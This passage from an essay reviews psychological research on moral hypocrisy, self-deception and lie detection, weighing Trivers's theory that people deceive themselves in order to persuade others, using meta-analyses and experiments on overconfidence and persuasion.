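While philosophers debated what self-deceivers believe, two groups of psychologists compared people's views of their own morality with their behavior. This comparison avoids the question of hidden beliefs and is closer to what an interviewer wants to know.

The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues began studying moral hypocrisy in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). Each participant had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant, who did not exist. One task earned tickets in a raffle for $30, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The second participant would supposedly believe that the tasks had been assigned by chance. In these studies, 70 to 80 percent of participants gave themselves the better task, though fewer than 10 percent said afterward that this was the most moral way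 to decide.

Batson and colleagues then gave participants a coin and mentioned that most people consider a coin flip fair. About half of them flipped it, in private. In the first such experiment, 9 of the 10 people who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task. The chance of a fair coin favoring at least 9 of 10 people is about 1 in 100. Ten people is a tiny sample, but in later experiments 85 to 90 percent of those who flipped also gave themselves the better task, about the same as among those who did not flip.

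One possible explanation is that participants flipped the coin without first deciding what each side meant, then chose the convenient meaning once it landed. To prevent this, Batson and colleagues labeled the sides in a study published in 1999. The results stayed just as lopsided, so some participants must have ignored the coin or flipped it again. But when participants made the decision in front of a mirror, those who flipped the coin assigned the tasks fairly. A mirror draws people's attention to themselves, and Batson suggests that this makes it harder to overlook a gap between their standards and their behavior.

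Participants had also filled in questionnaires about their sense of moral responsibility. Those who rated themselves as more responsible were more likely to display fairness by flipping the coin, but no more likely to give the other person the better task after flipping it. People who took the better task after a coin flip also rated their decision as more moral than people who took it without one did.

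This may not be self-deception. Some participants may have known they had cheated and lied about it on the questionnaire. They probably weren't trying to impress the other participant, who would never find out because the flip was private, but they knew the experimenter would read their answers.

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict their own and their peers' behavior, then compared the predictions with what happened. Several weeks before a charity sold daffodils on campus, 83 percent of students in a class predicted that they would buy at least one, and on average they expected 56 percent of their peers to do so. Only 43 percent did. In another study, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that their peers would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

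The gap between the two forecasts measures self-flattering bias, or how much more favorably people predict their own behavior than other people's. For the daffodils it was 27 percentage points. The students overestimated their peers by 13 points and themselves by 40, so the gap came from inflated self-predictions rather than cynicism about others.

These results are hard to explain by ignorance alone. A student may not foresee that she will be in a hurry or have no cash on the day of the sale, but she won't foresee this about her peers either. Epley and Dunning found that people used information about how most people behave when they predicted others' behavior, but neglected it when they predicted their own. The candidate does something similar when she draws the right conclusion from a stranger's files but not from her own. Vanity is one explanation. Another is that people know their own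 good intentions in detail but hardly know other people's, so they judge themselves by what they intend and others by what usually happens. Some students may also have given the answer that sounded best, since wrong predictions had no consequences for them.

### Von Hippel and Trivers's account

By 2011, there was good evidence that people judge themselves with a bias partly tied to what they want, but little good evidence that they secretly know the truth. That year, the social psychologist William von Hippel and Trivers tried to connect these findings to the 1976 theory in a long article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints comments from other researchers alongside its main articles.

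von Hippel and Trivers argue that people can deceive others in many ways besides outright lying. Someone can avoid a topic, exaggerate, or cast doubt on the facts. They propose that people can use every one of these methods on themselves, and therefore count as self-deception any bias that favors welcome over unwelcome information in line with a person's goals. Such a bias can enter at several stages:

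- **Gathering information.** People look for less evidence when they like what they have found so far. In one experiment, participants believed that a paper strip tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Those with an apparently bad result took longer to accept it and more often repeated the test.
- **Interpreting it.** Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing.
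- **Remembering it.** Students who had taken a course in study skills remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem to have worked.
- **Explaining one's own conduct.** People find acceptable reasons for what they did.
- **Repeating a lie.** Witnesses whom experimenters forced to invent events later reported some of these events freely, as memories.

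Ordinary expectations, rather than wishes, could explain some of these findings. A shopper surprised by a price at the till also checks the receipt more carefully, whether or not the mistake is in her favor. To separate wishes from expectations, von Hippel and Trivers point to experiments on self-affirmation, in which people first write about something they value in themselves. Afterward, they evaluate evidence against their views more evenhandedly. Writing about their kindness to friends gives people no information about the death penalty, so the bias must have served partly to protect their opinion of themselves.

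Von Hippel and Trivers explain how the self can be both deceiver and deceived through three kinds of dissociation, in which two mental processes can operate separately and disagree. One is between conscious and unconscious memory. People can keep a skill or a preference from an experience they no longer recall. Telling only some parts of a story can widen this gap, because it makes the omitted parts harder for both speaker and listener to recall. A job candidate who describes the three projects she finished on time in interview after interview may find it harder to recall the seven she finished late.

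Another dissociation is between conscious and unconscious attitudes. Psychologists try to measure unconscious attitudes with sorting tasks, which record how quickly someone pairs, say, faces of a certain group with pleasant words. A meta-analysis that von Hippel and Trivers cite found an average correlation of only 0.24 between scores on the best-known task and the attitudes people report. However, two measures also correlate weakly when one of them is unreliable, and a person's score on such a task often changes from day to day. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that people have a second, truer set of attitudes.

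The last dissociation is between automatic mental processes, which need little attention, and controlled ones, which need a lot. The best evidence for it is an experiment by the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008). As in Batson's studies, participants could give themselves the more pleasant of two tasks, and those who did so rated their behavior as fairer than observers rated the same behavior in someone else. But participants who had to keep a string of digits in mind while answering judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. Excusing oneself apparently takes mental effort. This suggests that the unflattering judgment was available all along, which Mele's account does not require. But the result does not show that participants held both judgments at once, since the digits may have prevented them from forming the kinder one.

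Von Hippel and Trivers claim that self-deception has three benefits for someone who is misleading others. She shows fewer tells, as Trivers had argued since 1976. She also saves mental effort, because a knowing liar has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind without mixing them up. And if others discover that her claim was false, they may punish her less, as Trivers had suggested with his example of the pocketed pens.

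The benefits of less effort and milder punishment matter more than they may seem to, because they do not depend on tells. Let *F* be the mental cost of lying knowingly, and *M* the penalty that a self-deceiver suffers when exposed, while a liar still suffers *L*. Self-deception then does better than lying when

(*d* − *e*)*G* + *dL* − *eM* + *F* > *C*.

Suppose that interviewers catch self-deceivers and knowing liars equally often, 20 percent of the time. With the earlier values (*G* = 10, *L* = 20 and *C* = 3) and a penalty of 10 for the self-deceiver, the left side is 4 − 2 + *F*, or 2 + *F*. Self-deception is then the better choice whenever *F*, the mental effort of lying, is greater than 1. Von Hippel and Trivers's version could still hold even if people are bad at spotting liars by their manner, but it would no longer be quite the theory that Trivers proposed. It would depend on how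 tiring it is to lie and how far people forgive sincerity. Forgiveness favors self-deceivers only up to a point, because a knowing liar can also claim to have made an honest mistake.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception lets people display more confidence than is justified, which helps them in courtship, leadership and competition. This extends the theory from specific lies to people's general opinion of themselves, and the extension attracted some of the sharpest criticism.

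### Objections and replies

Pinker accepts the theory for cases where someone is trying to fool an audience, and praises Trivers's 1976 sentence for its ratio of depth to length. But he complains that psychologists, occasionally including von Hippel and Trivers, dilute the theory by applying it to optimism, happiness and self-motivation. If a thermostat is inaccurate and its owner sets it higher to get the temperature he wants, the thermostat is wrong, but nobody would say it deceives itself. For Pinker, self-deception requires an accurate representation and a distorted one in the same mind, and the part holding the accurate one must control what the other part learns.

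Pinker applies this standard to an experiment in which people tended to pick out a flattering, digitally altered picture of their face as the real one. He asks whether any evidence shows that their brains also store an accurate picture, or that they actively suppress it. If not, these people have an inflated self-image, and the theory of self-deception adds nothing. Most of the biases that von Hippel and Trivers list would not count as self-deception either, because someone who stops looking for evidence while it still suits them never acquires the accurate representation.

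Von Hippel and Trivers take that last case as a reason to reject Pinker's standard. A seller who doesn't mention a car's accident deceives the buyer as effectively as if she had lied. If she instead avoids finding out about the accident, she can mislead the buyer sincerely, without knowing the truth at any level. In *Reflections on Self-Deception*, their response to the commentaries, they considered whether self-deception requires two representations and concluded that neither this nor any other objection required major changes to the theory.

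This dispute is partly about words, but the two kinds of self-deceiver would also face different risks. Someone who keeps an accurate record somewhere in her mind can still use it, for example to avoid promising a client an impossible date. Pinker thinks this keeps a self-deceiver in touch with reality. In the inequality, this lowers *C*. But she may also reveal what she knows, which raises *e*. With the original numbers, lowering *C* from 3 to 1 gains her 2, while raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.3 loses her 0.1 × 30 = 3, so she would do better without the hidden record. A self-deceiver of Mele's kind has no hidden knowledge to reveal, but she acts on her mistake everywhere.

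Some physiological evidence suggests that leaks may happen. According to PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, researchers measured skin conductance while participants interacted with each other. It was highest when participants actively deceived, lowest when they told the truth, and in between when they were unsure how well they had performed. The researchers interpret the intermediate level as an unconscious trace of deception. However, being unsure is itself stressful, so someone who has no hidden knowledge and merely fears being wrong could show the same result. A listener also might not notice so slight a difference.

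Pinker uses his argument about decision rules to answer the claim that self-deception benefits people even without an audience, for instance because optimists try harder or worry less. Defenders of a private benefit can say that brains are not perfectly designed. Pinker replies that anyone who says this has given up explaining why people are biased and is only asserting that whatever exists had to exist. The argument changes when there is an audience, because the audience's interests differ from the speaker's. A false belief can then be useful for its effect on other people, which no change in the speaker's own decision rule would produce.

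On this point von Hippel and Trivers are closer to Pinker than his criticism suggests. They explain the benefits of inflated confidence mainly through its effect on others, such as employers, rivals and potential partners. An overconfident candidate might get a job because she seems so sure of herself, without ever telling a specific lie. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, since nearly everything people believe about themselves may at some time impress somebody. Moreover, most of the experiments that von Hippel and Trivers cite measured how individuals handled information, not whether anyone else was persuaded.

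In their commentary *Protesting Too Much* (2011), Ryan McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Dražen Prelec argue that people signal to themselves rather than to others. People can value an action both for its results and for the good news it gives them about themselves. In the cold-water experiment, suppose a student values ten more seconds of pain at −2 and evidence of a healthy heart at +5. She will keep her arm in the water unless she discounts the evidence because she produced it herself. Such discounting would explain why most of the students who admitted trying took no comfort from the result.

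McKay and colleagues think that self-signaling also explains why some self-deceivers repeat their claims like a ritual, and why what they say often differs from what they truly believe. A man who announces every morning that his marriage is happy sounds uneasy about it. This is awkward for von Hippel and Trivers, who argue that self-deception makes people more convincing, because insisting too much makes them less so. McKay and colleagues also criticize them for ignoring that people find deceiving others morally unpleasant. Someone who dislikes thinking of herself as a liar has a reason to believe her own story even if no listener could tell whether she did.

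An evolutionary theorist can answer that self-signaling describes what people now get out of self-deception but doesn't explain why they care about good news they have made up themselves. The wish to think well of oneself may have evolved because people who had it made a better impression on others. The two accounts would then be compatible, and Trivers's theory would explain the origin of a motive that now also operates in private. But the theory would no longer predict that people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade than when nobody is watching. If they deceive themselves equally in both cases, the theory loses much of its distinctive evidence.

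In his commentary *Get Thee to a Laboratory*, Dunning, a co-author of the daffodil study, says the theory is plausible but thinks that many findings in psychology count against it, and that researchers should test it directly instead of supporting it by indirect argument. He adds that people could also deceive without tells by not caring about the truth. A candidate who says whatever sounds good, without asking herself whether it is true, has no lie to hide and no false belief to act on. In the inequality, she would avoid both the liar's effort *F* and the self-deceiver's cost *C*, and von Hippel and Trivers's argument does not explain why natural selection would favor the self-deceiver over her.

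## 2003 to 2026: Whether lies are detectable enough for the theory to work

Trivers's original argument works only if people who knowingly lie give themselves away often enough for the benefit of a false belief to outweigh its harm. Psychologists have tested this in hundreds of experiments in which some people lie, others tell the truth, and listeners try to tell them apart. One large review combined the results on how liars behave, and another combined the results on how well listeners judge them.

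### Weak cues and poor judges

In 2003 the American psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed studies of how liars behave differently from truth tellers. They collected 1,338 measurements of 158 possible cues, such as fidgeting, looking away, a higher voice or a lack of detail. For each cue in each study, they divided the difference between liars and truth tellers by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual speakers vary. The result, called Cohen's *d*, put studies with different measurements on one scale so that the reviewers could average them.

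Nearly three quarters of the cues had no relation to lying. Across 88 cues, the median difference between liars and truth tellers was 0.10 standard deviations. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that this means the two groups overlap by 96 percent. Someone using a cue of this strength to pick the liar out of a pair would be right about 53 times in 100. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that small studies and journals' preference for striking results may have greatly inflated many of the published effects, so even the cues that look strong may be weaker than they seem.

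Listeners might still detect lies well by combining many weak cues. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, measured how well people do by pooling results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, half of them lies. Each message lasted just under a minute and came from a different stranger. Average accuracy across the separate groups of judges was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving more weight to the more precise figures barely changed the average.

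The best group scored 73 percent and the worst 31, but such extreme scores came from groups that made few judgments, as one would expect if luck produced them. In 20 comparisons, professionals such as police officers, psychiatrists and job interviewers did no better than other people who judged the same messages.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?*, another meta-analysis, found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that they fail mainly because liars' behavior provides only weak ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the cues are weak because most liars regard their own lies as minor or necessary and feel little guilt. This differs from the common image of liars as anxious and ashamed. A candidate who tells herself that everyone exaggerates in interviews can stay calm while remembering every late project. She gets the benefit that Trivers attributes to self-deception without believing her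 own lie.

### How much self-deception could gain

The 54 percent figure averages judges' accuracy on lies and on true statements. They recognized 47.6 percent of lies and 61.3 percent of true statements, and mistook the other 38.7 percent of true statements for lies. That error rate limits what self-deception can achieve, because someone who sincerely believes a false claim can at best look like an honest person, and honest people often look suspicious.

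In the inequality from the 1976 theory, the chance of detection is then 0.476 for a knowing liar and at least 0.387 for a self-deceiver. The gap is at most about 0.09, less than half of what the original job-interview example assumed. With the same stakes of 30, it is worth at most 2.7, slightly less than the cost of 3 for holding the false belief. The stakes and the cost are invented, so the comparison doesn't refute Trivers, but with these detection rates self-deception beats lying only when the stakes are at least 11 times the cost of the belief.

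The gap is probably smaller outside the laboratory. Experimenters ask judges to look for lies, but the American communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory, published in 2014, that people normally believe what they hear, without considering deception, until something makes them suspicious. If listeners considered deception in only one conversation in five, the gap would fall below 2 percentage points and the benefit to about 0.5.

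However, an average can hide large differences between liars. Levine suggests that a few transparent liars may account for much of the judges' small success. The two percentages would be the same if one liar in seven always gave herself away and the other six looked exactly like honest people. Self-deception would then be worth about 18 to the transparent liar and nothing to the rest, so Trivers's argument could still hold for a minority of bad liars. Levine also stresses that some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth. Bad liars' descendants could therefore have become better at looking honest without deceiving themselves.

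The speakers in these experiments knew that they were lying, because the experimenters had asked them to. If they rarely gave themselves away, people can evidently hide the truth without deceiving themselves first. This weakens a reply that a defender of the theory might make, that lies are hard to detect today because self-deception gave liars the advantage in an evolutionary arms race. Bond and DePaulo do suggest that liars and detectors may have reached an equilibrium, since much better detectors would discourage lying and much better liars would make honesty rarer.

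### Higher stakes and familiar listeners

Liars in many laboratory studies lose little if they are caught, so defenders of the theory can reasonably object that signs of lying appear when a liar has something to fear. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated. Across the whole literature, though, accuracy was 53.4 percent for unmotivated speakers and 53.9 percent for motivated ones.

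Motivation had a clearer effect on how speakers looked. Judges who watched silent video believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers but only 47 percent of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo think that the fear of being disbelieved makes people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. This complicates Trivers's theory, because a self-deceiving job candidate doesn't fear being caught in a lie, but if she badly wants the job, she still fears that the interviewer won't believe her.

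Experimenters can rarely make lying as dangerous as it sometimes is in life. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues avoided this problem in 2012 by studying people who had pleaded on television for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had killed that relative. Frame-by-frame coding of the videos showed less activity in the killers' "grief muscles" and more traces of smiling. This is some of the best evidence that serious lies produce visible signs. But coding a recording can reveal signs that a listener would miss, and the killers had to fake an intense emotion, which a job candidate describing her punctuality does not. Bond and DePaulo report that ordinary people's accuracy in judging high-stakes lies is also within a few percentage points of 50 percent.

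Listeners may notice more lies than they admit. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that anyone who calls a statement a lie brands the speaker a liar and risks being wrong. A hunter who suspects a lie might therefore accuse nobody and share his meat with someone else, which would hurt the liar just as much. If so, judges should do better when they can express doubt without making an accusation. But judges in 107 groups rated honesty on a scale, and they separated lies from truths slightly less well than judges who had to choose between the two. This is evidence against listeners having much suspicion that they don't voice, though people could still avoid a liar because of an unease they cannot report.

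The other objection to the experiments is that our ancestors seldom had to judge strangers. Knowing a speaker's usual manner helps a little. In 21 comparisons, judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker scored 55.9 percent, and those without it scored 52.3 percent. People learn much less about a speaker from a few minutes of video than from years of living in the same band. Bond and DePaulo left studies of acquaintances out of their averages, but they note that long-term acquaintances also perform close to chance. Familiarity also makes people more trusting. After adjustment for other differences between studies, judges believed 62 percent of statements from speakers they had seen before and 55 percent from those they had not.

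### Tells and facts

A neighbor of many years does remember who returned the last favor. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study that asked people how they had discovered a lie. People rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time. Discovery usually took days, weeks or months, and involved physical evidence or other people. Liars therefore do risk being caught, and the risk may be considerable, but it comes mostly from facts that contradict the lie, which remain even if the liar sincerely believes it.

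Checking the facts may even expose self-deceivers more often than knowing liars. A job candidate who knows that an employer has her last seven late projects on file will try to keep the interviewer from contacting that employer, but one who believes her own story may offer the employer's phone number. If she is exposed more often than the liar, she can do worse than the liar even before counting the other harm her false belief does her.

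Tells could still matter by prompting people to look for facts. Suppose the interviewer calls the last employer only of candidates who seem deceptive, and the call always exposes a false claim. He would catch 47.6 percent of knowing liars and at least 38.7 percent of self-deceivers, so the gap is again at most 9 points. If he also checks some candidates at random, the gap shrinks.

Trivers has a better defense if punishment is severe, because a small difference in detection rates matters more when a caught liar loses more. Suppose that exposure means a loss of 500 instead of 20, as expulsion from a band might, and that listeners catch 1.5 percent of knowing liars and 0.5 percent of self-deceivers. If a successful lie still gains 10 and the false belief still reduces the self-deceiver's payoff by 3, the liar expects 2.35 and the self-deceiver 4.45. An honest person gets 0, so a difference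 of one percentage point in detection is enough to make self-deception the best of the three choices.

But this works only if the facts hardly ever come out. Suppose the facts expose 5 percent of all false claims, and tells expose another 1 percent of knowing liars. The self-deceiver's expected payoff is then −18.5 and the liar's is −20.6, and honesty is far better than either. Severe punishment therefore supports the theory for claims that others can almost never check, such as what someone privately intended, and much less for claims about what that person did.

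Listeners could also judge a statement by how detailed it is, but they mostly don't. Verschuere and colleagues ran nine studies of whether people detect lies better when they attend only to detail. In two of them, 338 people judged 64 written alibis. When the researchers averaged all the ratings of each alibi, ratings of detail correctly sorted 65 to 67 percent of the alibis into true and false, while unguided judgments correctly sorted 50 to 52 percent. In a later study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and accepted as truthful anyone whose account scored at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They were right 79 percent of the time. Attending to just any single cue is not enough, since people who judged only by how often a speaker looked away did much worse than those who judged by detail.

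The interviewers rejected 14 of 21 liars and only 2 of 23 honest people, a gap of 58 points. If our ancestors had judged each other this way, self-deception could have been worth up to 17 to the candidate. The sample is small, and no comparison group of interviewers judged freely. The larger problem for the theory is that Verschuere and colleagues had to tell people which cue to use. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people about the same cue, and 35 percent thought liars give less detail while 37 percent thought they give more. Participants who knew more of the valid verbal cues were no better at spotting lies. Stated beliefs may understate what people sense intuitively, but the unguided judgments of the alibis were also intuitive and were at chance.

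It is also unclear whether self-deception would defeat this cue. Someone inventing an alibi has no memory to draw on, so her account lacks detail, and believing the alibi might help her fill it in. The candidate, however, did finish three projects on time, and she can describe them in as much detail as the interviewer likes while knowing about the other seven.

### Bodily signs of lying

Lying may leave traces in the body that no listener picks up. The skin-conductance experiment that suggested a leak in self-deceivers is reported in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026), by Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues at the University of Turin. They tested 32 volunteers. In each of 20 rounds, participants solved four logic problems and guessed whether they were among the best or the worst. A computer then told them, at random, that they were certainly or probably among the best or the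 worst. Whatever the feedback, they had to convince a woman posing as a lie-detection expert that they were among the best, by answering yes to her questions.

The researchers analyzed only the rounds in which participants had first rated themselves among the best. The participants' skin responses were about 44 percent larger when the computer had told them they were certainly among the worst, and about 16 percent larger when it had said "probably," than when it had told them they were certainly among the best. The researchers had expected uncertain claims to resemble true ones.

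The difference between clear lies and truths fits earlier research and is fairly strong statistically. The intermediate result for uncertain claims is much less secure. Only 21 participants gave usable skin data for clear lies, 28 for uncertain claims and 29 for truths, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The difference between uncertain claims and truths had a *p*-value of 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100. Even if the true difference is as large as the measured one, a repeat of the study with as many participants would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only a little more than half the time.

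The study has problems that a larger sample would not solve. The participants said yes because the instructions required it. Afterward they rated how convincing they had been, but nobody asked whether they believed what they had said. If their skin had responded to a hidden belief about their performance, "probably among the worst" should have produced a stronger response than "probably among the best." The two did not differ significantly, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

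The researchers did not test whether anyone could tell the lies from the truths, including the supposed expert, who was working with them. This is the most important missing measurement for Trivers's argument. Sensors on the participants' faces detected no reliable difference between lies, truths and uncertain claims, and in Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who could see only a speaker's face did no better than chance.

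## 2012 to 2026: Experiments on whether self-deception helps people persuade

Trivers's theory contains two claims that researchers can test separately. The first, the bias link, is that wanting to persuade others biases what a person privately believes. The second, the persuasion link, is that the biased belief makes the person more persuasive. The theory needs both. If, before every interview, job candidates wrongly came to believe they were punctual, but interviewers were no more impressed, the false belief would harm the candidates without benefiting them. If sincere belief did impress interviewers, but candidates were no more likely to form it when they had someone to impress, their self-deception would need another explanation.

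Trivers's argument requires that people persuade others better when they believe a claim than when they make the same claim without believing it. Confident candidates usually make a better impression than hesitant ones, but this doesn't show that belief itself helps, because a hesitant candidate can pretend to be confident.

### Overconfidence and reputation

The earliest of these studies mostly tested the persuasion link by examining whether overconfident people have better reputations. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. They also tested the bias link by prompting some participants to want status. These participants then rated themselves higher on skills that help people get ahead in business. But thinking about status differs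 from preparing to meet someone you have to persuade.

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked outside the laboratory for evidence that self-deception helps people persuade. They found that observers overrated students who were overconfident about their grades. But this correlation can arise without persuasion. Suppose a good student gets a C because she has a headache during the exam, when she and her classmates had all expected a B. She then counts as both overconfident and overrated, although her classmates based their expectation on her earlier work rather than on her opinion of herself.

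Murphy and colleagues (2017) followed 894 Australian schoolboys over two school years, which helps show whether overconfidence comes before its supposed benefits or after them. They compared three explanations of overconfidence: that it protects mental health, motivates people to achieve more, or makes them popular. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time. Overconfidence about sport or intelligence predicted neither better mental health nor better results in sport or school, which is some evidence against the first two explanations.

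The study of teenage boys is weaker evidence for Trivers. Overconfidence about intelligence did not make the boys more popular, and the researchers could only suggest afterward that intelligence mattered less to teenage boys than sport. A boy who thinks he is a good athlete may also join more teams and make friends there, without persuading anyone that he is better than he is. Another study, of 107 students, found that self-deception had a mating benefit only for women. An effect that appears in only part of a small sample may easily be due to chance.

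None of these studies compared people who overrated themselves with people who knew their real ability and bluffed. They also measured confidence that people already had, so they could not show that anyone had become overconfident in order to persuade.

### Forgetting, and choosing when to stop looking

Lu and Chang (2014) tested the bias link by studying memory, and found that people forgot more when deceiving a high-status listener. The theory predicts this if powerful listeners punish liars more severely, because a larger penalty makes avoiding detection more useful. But people also tend to be more nervous in front of someone important, and nervousness can impair memory.

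Trivers did not test his theory himself until he met von Hippel. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested both links in one experiment. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark, and promised a bonus based on how effective it was. Some had to present Mark as likable and others as unlikable, while the rest could convey whatever impression they had formed.

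Participants learned about Mark by watching a series of short videos, and could stop after any of them. For some, the early videos showed Mark doing good things, such as returning a wallet, and the later ones showed him doing bad things, such as punching a friend. Others saw the bad behavior first. Among participants who had to present Mark as likable, those who saw the good videos first stopped watching sooner. They also came to like Mark more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. Participants who had to present him as unlikable showed the opposite pattern.

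This is evidence for the bias link, because participants' assigned task affected what they learned and then what they believed. But stopping early can be a sensible way to do the task. A writer who needs three examples of Mark's kindness has no reason to keep watching once she has them. If she then thinks well of Mark, her mistake is forgetting that she stopped when the evidence suited her. Von Hippel and Trivers would count this as self-deception, but Pinker would not.

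The evidence for the persuasion link is weaker, because the experimenters did not assign participants' opinions of Mark directly. People who liked him more wrote better essays in his favor, but they may also have had better material or found the task more interesting. If sincere belief did help these writers, it was not by removing signs of lying such as a shaky voice or a nervous face, because the audience only read the essays.

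### Paying people for their private beliefs

Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) tested both links more strictly, with listeners in the same room. In a Munich laboratory, 288 participants had ten minutes to solve 15 pattern puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. The researchers put them in anonymous groups of four and did not tell them whether they had scored in the top two of their group. They then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. They did not tell the other half about the meetings.

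Before any meetings, all participants privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two. To reward honest answers, the researchers gave each participant a bet that paid €3 if she was in the top two. The computer drew a percentage at random. If that was higher than her stated probability, she instead received a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning €3. Suppose she thinks her chances are 50 percent but says 70. If the computer draws 60, she keeps a bet that she thinks has a 50 percent chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given her a lottery ticket with a 60 percent chance.

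The contestants' average answer was 62.0 percent, and the control group's was 57.8 percent. The difference of 4.2 percentage points had a *p*-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold. Excluding one person in the control group who answered 5 percent raises that group's average only to about 58.2, but the difference is then no longer significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that this person was not in the top two, and that the theory predicts such realism to be rarer among people with someone to persuade. That is a fair reason to keep the observation, but the result needs to be replicated because its significance depends on one answer out of 288.

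In a replication with 400 new participants, the people who expected to persuade averaged 60.8 percent and the control group 54.4, a difference of 6.4 points (*p* = 0.006). With both samples combined, the *p*-value was below 0.001. This is good evidence for the bias link.

The payments for accuracy were a weaker incentive than they seem. If the computer is equally likely to draw any percentage, a participant who exaggerates by 4 points loses a quarter of a cent on average, and one who exaggerates by 20 points loses 6 cents. A contestant who preferred to give a flattering answer would therefore lose almost nothing by doing so. However, the same was true of people in the control group, so this preference explains the difference between the groups only if expecting to persuade someone makes the preference stronger. In the second experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether contestants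 wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter, to feel less guilty about lying, or to enjoy looking forward to a good result. They found no evidence for any of these motives, but suggestive evidence that a wish to be persuasive played a part.

Two people in each group of four are in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 percent. People in the control groups, who had no one to persuade, overrated their chances by 7.8 points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second. The prospect of persuading someone added 4.2 and 6.4 points. About half of the contestants' overconfidence was therefore also present in people with no one to persuade. Students in Epley and Dunning's daffodil study likewise overrated their own generosity when they had nobody to win over. A defender of Trivers could say that people overrate themselves out of habit because they so often have someone to impress,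 but these experiments give no direct evidence of that.

### Does private confidence persuade an employer?

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed to change contestants' confidence without changing their ability. Before the meetings, they showed each contestant a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two urns. For contestants in the top two, the urn contained 15 black balls and 5 red ones. For the others, it contained 15 red and 5 black. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing the misleading color. Two people who had done equally well could end up with different confidence by luck.

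The former control group now played the employers. Each employer met four contestants, one at a time behind a partition. The contestant said a single sentence stating the percentage chance that she was in the top two. The employer had a few more seconds to study her face and body language, and later estimated the same probability. More accurate estimates gave employers a better chance of winning €10, and a contestant earned €15 if a randomly chosen employer rated her among the best two.

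Among contestants with the same actual result, those who had drawn a black ball received evaluations 5.65 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's evaluation by 0.32 points. Together, these figures imply that a black ball raised confidence by nearly 18 points. The 0.32 estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57) and comes from the two thirds of sessions without lie-detection training, which had 96 contestants. At the stated odds, only about 24 of them would have drawn a misleading ball.

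When the researchers statistically held the stated number constant, an extra point of private confidence still raised evaluations by 0.29 points. Private confidence therefore didn't work only by leading contestants to name higher numbers, as it probably does. This is close to the comparison that Trivers's theory requires, because of two contestants who both claimed 80 percent, employers gave more credit to the one who believed it. They must have noticed something besides the number, though it may have been that good news put contestants in a better mood and made them more likable. A contestant who becomes more confident after drawing a black ball is also responding to real evidence, so the experiment shows that sincere confidence can persuade, whether or not it comes from self-deception.

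Combining the two results gives an estimate of how much the contestants gained by deceiving themselves. Expecting an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points in one experiment and 6.4 in the other. At 0.32 evaluation points per point of confidence, this would raise an employer's evaluation by 1.3 to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Among contestants with the same private confidence, each extra point in the number they stated went with an evaluation 0.28 points higher. A contestant could therefore have gained about as much by claiming an extra 5 to 7 points without believing them. The claims were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bluffing was a good substitute for this amount of self-deception.

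### The test of the arms race that failed

Trivers's theory also predicts that if self-deception evolved to get past listeners who can spot lies, sincere confidence should be more useful against listeners who are better at spotting them. In their most direct attempt to test this, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave employers in a third of their sessions a three-minute lesson in lie detection. They told the employers to look for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that did not match the words, and warned them that avoiding eye contact is an unreliable sign of lying.

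The test failed because, by chance, very few contestants drew a ball of a misleading color. About 12 of the 48 contestants in these sessions should have drawn one. Nearly everyone therefore received news that matched their performance, and the data could hardly separate employers' responses to confidence from their responses to real ability. An extra point of confidence was estimated to lower evaluations by 0.25 points, with a confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.10. Taken literally, the results mean that the trained employers ignored confidence and recognized ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele find this surprising, since the lesson was about lies and not about ability, and they report the result only for completeness.

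Even with better luck, a short lesson on signs such as fidgeting might not have made employers better judges, because these signs are weak or useless in most studies of lying. The contestants also did not know about the lesson, so the experiment could have shown whether sincere confidence is more useful against a trained listener, but not whether people deceive themselves more when they expect one.

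### Letting people choose their own feedback

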